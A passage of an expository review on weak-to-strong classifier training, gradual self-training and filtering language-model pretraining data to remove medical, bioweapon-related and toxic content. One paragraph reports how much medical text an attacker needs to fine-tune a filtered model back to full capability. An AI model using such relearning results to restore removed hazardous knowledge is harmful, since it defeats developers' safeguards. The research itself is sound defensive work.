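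On the language tasks, a change to the training objective helped much more than the chain. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term mainly reduced how often the student copied the teacher's mistakes. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, which had less knowledge of their own to rely on.

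Even without it, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. They still copied some, and more training could make this worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels was highest recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

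More recent evidence on chains is less encouraging. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested chains on school and competition maths with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores each token. Students always became better than their smaller teachers, and the largest student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher. But every chain through intermediate sizes reached a lower peak than direct training from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate.

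The formula that Bao and colleagues fitted to their results suggests why. For teachers no larger than the student,

student's remaining error ≈ 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^(0.27) × (teacher's remaining error)^0.95

S and T are the sizes of the student and the teacher in billions of parameters. Between two equally accurate teachers, the smaller one is better, and doubling the teacher's size at the same accuracy raises the student's error by about 21%. A teacher six times larger would need about 40% less error to be equally useful. Bao and colleagues included the chain results when they fitted the formula, so it summarises the chains rather than predicting them. It may also not apply to classifiers, which learn from finished labels.

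The closest evidence for a yes-or-no classifier is the small improvement on Burns and colleagues' language tasks. It seems best to train the largest student the budget allows, using the first teacher directly, and to add intermediate models only if they do better on the anchor set. Intermediate models also require more compute, since each has to be trained and then label a new set of items.

### Moving gradually to different data

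A teacher is usually most reliable on items similar to those it was trained on. If the items a developer cares about are very different, the teacher's labels for them may be too poor to learn from. Gradual self-training works towards those items through intermediate data. The teacher labels items slightly different from its training data, a student trains on those labels, and the student then labels items that are a little more different.

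Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this on American yearbook portraits. The classifier learned to predict gender from 2,000 labelled photographs taken from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973, after hairstyles, clothing and photography had changed. Another test started with upright handwritten digits and ended with digits rotated by almost 60 degrees.

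| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data pooled together | 79% | 38% |
| Gradual self-training | 84% | 88% |

The pooled method used the same intermediate data as the gradual one, so the large difference in their results came from the order of the steps. A classifier for upright digits can correctly label most digits rotated by a few degrees, and its successor can label those rotated a little further. The original classifier's labels for the most rotated digits are mostly wrong, so training on them early helps little.

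Regularisation was essential. Accuracy on the rotated digits was 84% with it and 46% without it. An unconstrained student can reproduce its teacher's labels perfectly by staying the same as its teacher, so training need not change it. Increasing the data to 20,000 images at each angle did not solve this, as accuracy was still 55% without regularisation and 87% with it.

Soft labels reduced accuracy on the digits to 44% for a similar reason, since a student that copies its teacher's probabilities also receives no training signal to change. Takahashi got better results with soft labels by making many small updates, each with some regularisation, on data that did not shift.

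### How fast errors can build up

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much each step can add to the error. It applies to linear classifiers and uses a loss between 0 and 1 that counts wrong answers and also penalises right answers too close to the boundary. Let m be the margin, the distance from the boundary at which a correct answer stops being penalised. Let q be the furthest that any item moves in one step, as a fraction of m. If q is less than 1, then

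new loss ≤ 2/(1 − q) × old loss + smallest possible loss + sampling error

Dividing by 1 − q accounts for items that cross the boundary when the data shifts. The factor of 2 appears because the student may copy all the resulting wrong labels and make as many new mistakes trying to fit them.

If q is 0.2, the first term alone multiplies the loss by 2.5 at each step, so an initial loss of 1% could reach 98% after five steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the data doesn't shift, the loss can grow only in proportion to the number of rounds. An idealised version of gradual self-training finds the best classifier at every step, so errors don't build up, if each class forms a round cloud, the first classifier is close to the best one, the shifts are small and unlabelled data is unlimited.

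Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it. With T steps, n unlabelled items per step and an average distance Δ between successive datasets, the final error is at most

initial error + a constant × (TΔ + T/√n) + a term that shrinks as nT grows

TΔ is the total length of the path from the original data to the final data. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the same interpretation. The T/√n term is the sampling error that accumulates over the steps, so unnecessary steps add error. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, the final error fell and then rose as they used more steps.

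The improved bound limits how much the error can grow, but it does not prove that gradual self-training helps. Wang and colleagues' proof starts from a lemma that limits how much any fixed classifier's error can change between two datasets. Applying this lemma once to the original classifier, from the first dataset to the last, gives a similar bound without any retraining or accumulated sampling error. The support for gradual self-training therefore comes mainly from experiments, such as those with portraits and digits, and from theory for special kinds of data.

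How the data changes also matters. In another test with digits, Kumar and colleagues mixed upright digits with a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with no intermediate angles. The mix changed gradually, but each rotated digit was as unfamiliar as before, and accuracy was 33.5%, almost the same as without intermediate steps.

A developer extending a mathematics classifier from textbooks to web forums could run into the same problem by just adding more forum posts each round. It would probably be better to add lecture notes first, then worked solutions, then tidy forum answers, because each kind of text resembles the one before it.

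## Filtering a training corpus with a poor classifier

Most of the classifiers discussed so far supplied labels for training another classifier. A classifier can also filter a language model's training data, and it can be useful for this even with a very low F1 score. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, of which 100 belonged to the category, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate had an F1 of only 0.26. If a developer wants to remove that category, deleting every flagged document removes 90 of the 100 unwanted documents and 5% of the others. The unwanted share of the corpus falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

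Lowering the threshold can improve the filter even as it lowers the F1 score. If recall rises to 99% and false alarms to 30%, F1 drops to 0.06, but only one unwanted document remains. The developer also loses 2,970 good documents, which may not matter much if the web can supply more. Even the original threshold would be poor for collecting documents in the category instead of removing them, because 85% of those collected would not belong.

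Random errors do more lasting damage in a filter than in training labels, where correct labels can outweigh them. Nothing corrects a filter's misses, because the language model trains on every unwanted document that gets through. In a corpus of 400 million documents with the same 1% base rate, a filter with 90% recall would leave 400,000 unwanted documents.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

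Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train language models that know biology but not medicine. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, which is hard to measure in models as small as theirs (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters). They counted treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychology or non-medical genetics. They filtered FineWeb-Edu token by token, so an article on growing vegetables in water could lose a few words about food poisoning and keep the rest.

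Labels for individual tokens are hard to obtain, so Rathi and Radford took them from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token in context as a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild these lists from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as health in general or research on one drug.

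Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One Claude model described each feature and another judged whether the description was medical. Discarding unreliable descriptions left 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four standard deviations above their average activation. To catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", the researchers then spread the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and from there to its neighbours.

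Running the Gemma model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on its labels for a sample. Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on the text on both sides of it, but an ordinary language model uses only the text before it. They therefore trained pairs of small models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and joined their two representations of each token. The classifier on top was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the joined representation and applies a cutoff. A probe is less able than a full network to learn accidental patterns in noisy labels.

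The classifier with 224 million parameters in each direction reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text. A pair with 61 million in each direction reached 0.880, and a probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812.

Rathi and Radford filtered the flagged tokens in two ways. The first left the tokens visible but did not train the model to predict them. The second also replaced them with a placeholder, and it worked better. With the second method, the largest model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token and document filtering both brought scores on two sets of medical exam questions close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

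The document classifier had an F1 of 0.941, higher than the token classifier's 0.894, but the two scores are for different tasks with different reference labels. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Even perfect document labels would therefore delete a lot of unrelated text and miss short medical passages in documents about something else. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

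### A small teacher and a larger student

Rathi and Radford also tried to train a good classifier on labels from a worse one. Each teacher was a probe on a pair of models with 13 million parameters each, and was trained on up to half of the original training set. The teacher then labelled the other half, and a student probe on the 224-million-parameter pair was trained on those labels. The students became more accurate than their teachers at the token level but were consistently less accurate at the document level.

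Rathi and Radford don't explain this difference, so any explanation is a guess, but it may come from the number of labels. Half of the training set contained about four million tokens but only 64,000 documents, and the student's probe had about 1,800 weights. That is over 2,000 labels per weight for tokens and 36 for documents, so random errors may have averaged out for tokens but not for documents. The small teacher's probe had only about 250 weights, so it would have been less able to fit noise. However, tokens from the same document resemble each other, so four million of them carry less information than four million independent tokens would.

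Token-level and document-level teachers may also make different kinds of errors. A token-level teacher that mislabels "virus" in an article on computer security will probably label most of the surrounding words correctly, and the student can learn from those labels. If a document-level teacher mislabels the article, the student gets no correct label for it, and similar articles may well have the same wrong label, like the football tables in the earlier example.

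Another of Rathi and Radford's experiments fits this explanation. They gave every token the label of its document, which wrongly marks many ordinary words in medical articles as medical. A token classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse than one trained on the autoencoder's labels. Ordinary words also appear in non-medical documents, where they are labelled correctly, and these correct labels largely offset the wrong ones.

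Training a token-level student on 64,000 tokens, each from a different document, would help separate the two explanations. If the student still beat its teacher, the number of labels could not be the main explanation. A developer who wants to filter whole documents could still bootstrap with tokens, then remove documents with a large share of flagged tokens.

### Random errors and very low thresholds

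To find out how accurate a filter needs to be, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their best classifier's labels at random before filtering. A label is correct after this step if the classifier was right and the label stayed the same, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip happened to correct it. With accuracy a and flip rate r,

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The classifier's accuracy was 0.89. Flipping 10% of its labels leaves 0.89 × 0.9 = 80.1% of tokens correctly labelled and corrects the labels of another 0.1 × 0.11 = 1.1%, so the error rises from 11% to 18.8%. The first few percentage points of added error did the most damage to the filter.

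Suppose a classifier used to filter out medical text misses 10% of medical tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Flipping 10% of its outputs at random raises those rates to 18% and 14%. The language model then trains on nearly twice as much medical text and loses nearly three times as much of everything else.

Rathi and Radford propose compensating for a poor classifier by setting the threshold so low that the filter removes almost all medical tokens, along with many others. A large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains. In their tests with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better combination of low medical ability and high general ability as the models grew, although it also made the models worse at other subjects.

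Rathi and Radford varied the threshold only for their best classifier, so the evidence that lowering it compensates for a poor one is indirect. A lower threshold cannot undo random flips, since they don't depend on the classifier's scores. It helps only if the missed tokens still score higher than most harmless ones. If the classifier gives a whole group of medical tokens very low scores, the threshold may have to fall so far that little of the corpus is left. When Rathi and Radford set every classifier's threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate classifiers still made better filters.

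Adding a filter partway through training is also less effective than filtering from the start. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective. A developer who expects a much better classifier soon may do well to wait for it before starting a long training run.

Training can also use the documents a filter caught to compensate for the ones it missed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) first removed the 20% of the corpus with the highest medical scores. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one gradient ascent step on the highest-scoring removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This should suit a poor classifier, because mistakes are usually rarest among the top-scoring documents.

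Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring a filtered model with a billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one. The attacker needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering, 230,000 after token filtering, and 2.1 million after document filtering with the reverse steps. All of these are small amounts, but adding the reverse steps to document filtering raised the requirement about 20 times. The reverse steps hardly changed the model's general ability, though its performance in biology fell somewhat more than with document filtering alone.

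Glarou and Jaggi used the same document classifier to pick medical web pages for one of their tests, so that test leaves out any kind of medical page the classifier misses. This problem doesn't affect the attack results, which are based on research papers from PubMed, a medical database.

### A keyword filter with 44% precision

A much cruder filter also worked at a larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a large language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, then removed every document that contained at least two of them. On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the filter had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its accuracy was 55%, lower than the 64% it would have had by flagging nothing.

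The filter's imprecision mattered less in practice than the test set suggests. Many of the harmless test documents were biology papers or web pages that the keywords had already flagged. The filter removed 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, so it wrongly removed at most that share. The recall figure may be too high, however, because most of the unwanted test documents were papers like those that supplied the keywords, or rewritten versions of such papers. An informal explanation that avoids technical terms would pass the filter.

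O'Brien and colleagues also tried a milder filter, in which a trained classifier checked the documents flagged by the keywords and restored those it classified as harmless. They tested both filters in the main part of training and in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of questions related to biological threats, where guessing scores 25%, and on four general benchmarks.

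| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Threat-related questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The four filtered models showed about equally little knowledge. The apparent gains in general ability come mostly from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

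The classifier's threshold was just 0.0105, so it removed documents even at an estimated probability of about 1%. This removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. That raises recall, but it also makes long harmless documents more likely to be removed. If each harmless chunk has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the errors are independent, a harmless document with 20 chunks has an 18% chance of being removed.

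In a blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats the same 44% precision as a serious weakness. It proposes confining unwanted knowledge to one part of the network during training so that developers can delete that part afterwards, and finds that this tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. The disagreement is partly about what the lost documents are worth. Four general benchmarks may not reveal damage to a model's knowledge of a specialised field such as virology, where wrongly removed documents are likely to be concentrated.

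A perfect filter would also have limits. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one.

### Good test scores and poor filters

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found that the classifier with the best test score did not make the best filter. They were trying to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate some by answering harmful and harmless science questions. On this test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a definition of harmful content had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples had 0.94.

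The prompted model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues compared the small classifier alone with a two-step filter that combined it with the prompted model. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing. The two-step filter raised accuracy slightly.

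Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated test documents differed too much from real web pages, or that a prompt could not convey a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples could. A difference of 0.02 in F1 is also small enough that a different test set could reverse it. If the second step could only restore documents that the first had flagged, it would also have lowered recall, but this would not explain a score higher than the unfiltered model's.

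Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 by training models at several thresholds and looking for a drop in dangerous knowledge without a significant drop elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105, but the two numbers are not comparable because each classifier distributes its scores differently. It is more useful to compare how much data each threshold removes and what happens to models trained on the rest.

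In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) had found an even larger mismatch in models that score how well a caption matches an image. Such a model can classify images, by scoring each possible label as a caption, or filter captioned images from the web. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, did not correlate with its value as a filter. One model performed 30% worse than OpenAI's on ImageNet but was just as good at filtering.

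A filter's quality depends heavily on clean training data. Fang and colleagues trained filters on ten million captioned images, replacing more and more of a high-quality collection with unfiltered web data. The models' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but their usefulness as filters dropped sharply once even a small part of the training data was unfiltered, leaving them only slightly better than no filter. This is probably because a filter has to reject captions that don't match their images, and training on mismatched pairs teaches it to accept them.

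These results are compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that more accurate classifiers make better filters. Their classifiers all did the same task, and their test pages came from the corpus they were filtering. Chen and colleagues tested on artificial documents, and ImageNet accuracy measures image recognition instead of the ability to spot a bad caption. An F1 score is therefore most useful for comparing similar classifiers on a sample of the corpus. Otherwise, it is safer to train small language models on the output of each filter.

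### Why filters for quality work

A quality filter trained to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web pages is usually said to work by finding pages similar to that collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested this explanation by training 350-million-parameter models on data filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on school science questions. But for most of the high-quality collections they tried, it eventually made the models worse at predicting text from the collection itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

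The explanation lies in what the classifier measures. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page by the ratio

how common such pages are in the good collection / how common they are on the web

A page can get a high score because it is unlike ordinary web text, even if similar pages are not especially common in the good collection. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one good collection into ten parts by score and found that stricter filtering made models better at predicting the highest-scoring part but much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also closest to the science questions. They conclude that the main benefit comes from removing bad pages.

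Obviously bad pages are easier to recognise than excellent ones, so a poor classifier is better suited to removing the former than selecting the latter. It is less clear how bad a page has to be before removing it helps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered web sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. The unfiltered data gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but the best for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models could even learn from extra web pages whose words had been shuffled.

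A larger computing budget therefore favours a looser quality filter. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a web corpus of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model. A very large model's ability to learn from poor data could be a problem for developers who want to remove a subject, because the model might learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models.

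Nait Saada and colleagues also used a filter's output to train another filter. They kept the top 20% of a web corpus according to a first classifier, trained a second classifier to distinguish those pages from the rest of the web, and kept the top 1% by its scores. A model trained on the result answered 53.8% of questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the first selection. But the second selection was also much stricter, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new classifier and how much from keeping fewer pages.

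## Filtering again with a model trained on the filtered corpus

Nait Saada and colleagues used the pages that one filter had kept to train a second, better filter. Robin Young has proposed taking this idea much further to remove harmful text. In Young's procedure, iterative corpus curation, a developer trains a language model on a corpus, uses it to flag harmful documents, removes them, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model then classifies the remaining documents, and the process repeats until a model flags nothing in its own training data. Young proves several theorems about the procedure but reports no experiments, and calls on groups that can afford to pretrain models to try it.

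A model trained on cleaner text may detect harmful documents that its predecessor missed. Fang and colleagues' image filters give this some support, since they became much worse as soon as a little unfiltered data entered their training set. The process must also stop eventually, because the corpus is finite and each round can only remove documents, so some round will remove none. The result is easier to inspect than a network's weights because people can read the documents. If two successive models classify a document differently, a person can read it to see how the classification has drifted. Even a single round labels every document, which could help researchers study what a model has learned to prefer.

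### A corpus that approves of itself

The process can stop regardless of the quality of the remaining corpus. It stops if the corpus is empty, because there is nothing left to reject. It also stops if the model accepts every document in the first round, which leaves all the harmful text in place. The smallest labelling model in Kong and colleagues' experiments, which answered "yes" for about 98% of documents, would have come close to this. Between these extremes, a model with a consistent bias could cause the process to stop at a corpus that shares the bias.

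The proof also requires a model's verdicts to depend only on its training corpus. In practice, two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, so a borderline document may pass one round and fail the next. A document must pass every round to stay in the corpus. If every document has some chance of failing in each round, only an empty corpus is certain to stay unchanged.

The filtered corpus is usually too large to check by reading all of it. O'Brien and colleagues' corpus had 410 million documents, which would take one person about 3,400 working years to read at one minute each. People can read random samples instead, although rare content requires large ones. A good place to start is the much smaller set of documents on which successive models' verdicts differ. Two models trained on the same corpus will also disagree on some documents, so a developer should measure that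 rate first and treat only disagreement above it as a sign of drift. The developer also has to keep the removed documents and have each new model judge them again. Otherwise, the comparison will show which documents a later model newly rejects but miss those it would have restored. Even then, it won't reveal documents that every model wrongly approves.

### What later rounds remove

If each round catches a share p of the harmful documents still in the corpus, the share left after n rounds is

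(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.8, 20% of the targeted documents remain after one round and 0.03% after five. This calculation assumes that filter quality stays constant, which is a strong assumption, although Young treats it as a weak one. The documents that remain after a round are the ones the last filter missed, so they are harder than average for any similar model. In the merchant-matching experiment, two different models shared about half of their wrong labels, and a model retrained on most of the same corpus could easily share more with its predecessor.

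Suppose every generation of the classifier misses the same 10% of the harmful documents, perhaps because they avoid technical terms, and each round catches 80% of the others that remain. After n rounds, the fraction of harmful documents left is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ, which falls towards 10% instead of zero. Suppose also that each round wrongly removes 5% of the good documents.

| Rounds | Harmful documents left, constant 80% | Harmful documents left, a tenth invisible | Good documents left |
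|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 95% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 10.1% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 77% |

In a corpus of 10,000 documents, 100 of them harmful, the first round removes 72 harmful documents and 495 good ones. Rounds three to five together remove about four harmful documents and 1,270 good ones.

The loss of good documents could be smaller than this. If every model wrongly rejects the same kinds of document, the first round removes them all and the loss stays near 5%. But models that make the same mistakes on good documents will probably also miss the same harmful ones, so later rounds will catch little. The differences between generations that let a later model catch new harmful documents can also make it reject good documents that earlier models kept.

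How much the lost documents matter depends on the size of the model. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, large models eventually did best on unfiltered text, but a model with 15 million parameters would probably never do better on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. A group that tested iterative curation on very small models might therefore be misled into concluding that removing the documents did no harm.

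### Useful documents that are also harmful

Young also bounds how much ability the model can lose. The loss of useful documents is at most the share of useful documents that are also harmful, multiplied by the share of harmful documents that the filter removes.

This bound can fail. Suppose there are 100 harmful documents and 100 useful ones, with 10 documents in both groups, and the filter removes only those 10. It has removed 10% of the harmful documents, and 10% of the useful documents were also harmful, so by the bound, at most 10% × 10% = 1% of the useful documents should be lost. The actual loss is 10%, because all 10 of the removed documents were useful.

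The formula is right if the filter is equally likely to catch a harmful document whether or not it is useful. Real filters may well break this condition. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from scientific papers, so their filter was most likely to catch technical documents, which also teach the most biology. A safe bound for a filter that removes only harmful documents is the whole overlap, or 10% in the example. Any harmless documents removed by mistake add to this.

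### Repeated filtering of captioned images

The closest test so far uses captioned images instead of harmful text. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) started with 11.5 million image-caption pairs from the web, many of them mismatched. They trained a model to score how well a caption fits an image and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. They then trained a new model from scratch on those pairs and used it to filter again. Each model trained on 12.8 million examples, including repeats.

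The average score over 38 image tasks rose from 13.5 for the first model to 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6 for its successors. A filter based on OpenAI's much more heavily trained model gave 15.8. Every filter kept the same share of the pairs, so the rise from 14.6 to 15.4 must come from better selection. It was not clear that selection had improved in Nait Saada and colleagues' two-step filter. The last gain of 0.2 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

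This is good evidence that a model can improve its own filter for a round or two. Unlike in Young's procedure, however, each new model filtered the entire original pool, so a pair that one model rejected could return in the next round. If each round had instead kept 30% of what the previous one left, only 2.7% of the pairs would have survived three filters.

Repeated training from scratch was also a poor use of computing power. A single model trained on the unfiltered pairs for as long as the four rounds combined scored 18.4. A developer who mainly wants a capable model is therefore better off with the single longer run. This doesn't work for someone who wants to remove harmful text, because training longer on the unfiltered corpus would teach the model more of what it should not learn.

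Nicolicioiu and colleagues then tried a version that takes less compute, in which one model keeps training and periodically scores the whole pool. It keeps the low-scoring pairs but gives the top 30% double weight, so that they supply 46% of the training examples. Early in training, a model has difficulty both with pairs that are wrong and with pairs that are correct but hard to learn, and it can't yet tell them apart. If the hard pairs stay in the mix, the model can learn them later and then select them.

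With eight rounds of 12.8 million examples, ImageNet accuracy was 9.0% after training on all the data and 9.6% with this method. Training only on the pairs selected by OpenAI's model gave 7.3%, but adding those pairs to the full pool gave 9.8%. Strict selection may have hurt accuracy partly through repetition, because training on the selected pairs alone used each one about 30 times, compared with nine times for the full pool. In shorter runs, the selected pairs alone gave the best results.

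A new model trained from the start on the final mix reached 9.9%, so the gain came from better data, not from the order of the training data.

Fang and colleagues had earlier considered the same loop, in which better models make better filters, which in turn make better models, and wrote that "this does not seem to be true". But they compared models trained on different datasets, whereas Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared successive versions of one model and found that its value as a filter rose with its general performance. A developer can therefore expect a later version of the same model to filter better.

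### Llama 2 as a filter for Llama 3

Meta has used one generation of language model to filter the next generation's training data at very large scale. Meta (2024) reported that earlier Llama models were "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data", and that it therefore used Llama 2 to produce training data for Llama 3's quality classifiers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's Llama Team used Llama 2 to build quality classifiers. The team collected a sample of cleaned web documents, described its quality requirements in a prompt, and had Llama 2's chat model decide whether each document met them. It then trained DistilRoBERTa, a much smaller model, on those labels and used it to score the full corpus. The team built separate classifiers for code and reasoning the same way, with prompts targeting mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, or code mixed with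 ordinary language. Another classifier based on Llama 2 ranked documents in other languages.

This is the distillation method that Hugging Face used for FineWeb-Edu, but here the labelling model, Llama 2, was the direct predecessor of the model trained on the filtered data, Llama 3. The example covers only one generation step, and the corpus grew from 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Wrongly rejected documents matter less under these conditions because new web pages can replace them. Llama 2 judged documents for quality, and the team relied largely on lists of web domains to filter out unsafe and adult content, so Llama 3 did not depend on Llama 2 to recognise harm.

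Llama 3 being far better than Llama 2 is only weak evidence about the filter's effect, because the largest Llama 3 model was also trained with almost 50 times as much computing power as the largest Llama 2 model.

### Whether a cleaner model still recognises toxic text

Llama 2's training corpus did not go through many rounds of filtering. In iterative curation, each new judge is trained on a smaller amount of harmful text than the last, and may become worse at recognising such text.

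In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this for toxic text, meaning text that is profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. They trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some on versions of C4, a public web corpus, with documents above a chosen toxicity score removed. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the documents from 0 to 1. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it told the two apart. They also measured how often the models produced toxic text.

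The table shows two of the four recognition tests. Toxigen contains machine-generated statements about minority groups, and DynaHate contains examples written to fool classifiers. The last two columns give the average relative change over all tests of each kind.

| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxigen | DynaHate, round 4 | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
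| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and hardly affected recognition on Toxigen, but it lowered the DynaHate score by 8.6 points. The smaller differences may be noise, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points. On the Pile, a more varied corpus, the same threshold reduced recognition by only 2.7%.

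Having less data does not fully explain the drop on C4, since a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%. All the models were also trained on labelled toxic examples after pretraining, but this did not make up for what they had missed. The loss is worrying for repeated filtering because it fell on text written to fool classifiers, which is the kind most likely to survive the first round. The second classifier would be worse at spotting it.

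A gradual loss of recall would not by itself make repeated filtering fail. If a filter's recall starts at 80% and falls by a tenth of its value each round, five rounds still leave only 0.4% of the harmful documents. A type of harmful document that no generation of the filter detects is a much bigger problem, because it remains after every round.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of five points, and they trained two models on each mix. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, a reduction in clean text could not explain any change.

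When prompted to say whether a statement was toxic, models that had seen more 4chan posts did better. The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal activity. These are the kind of simple classifier that Rathi and Radford used to flag medical tokens. Probes on the model trained with 25% toxic data were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The clean model had learned most of the concept, perhaps because even a cleaned web corpus includes some toxic text.

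Li and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some share a direction in its internal space. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity shares its direction with harmless subjects, it is harder to detect and suppress.

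The effect on suppression was much larger. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of Toxigen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, and preference training rewards the model for the better of two answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
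| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |

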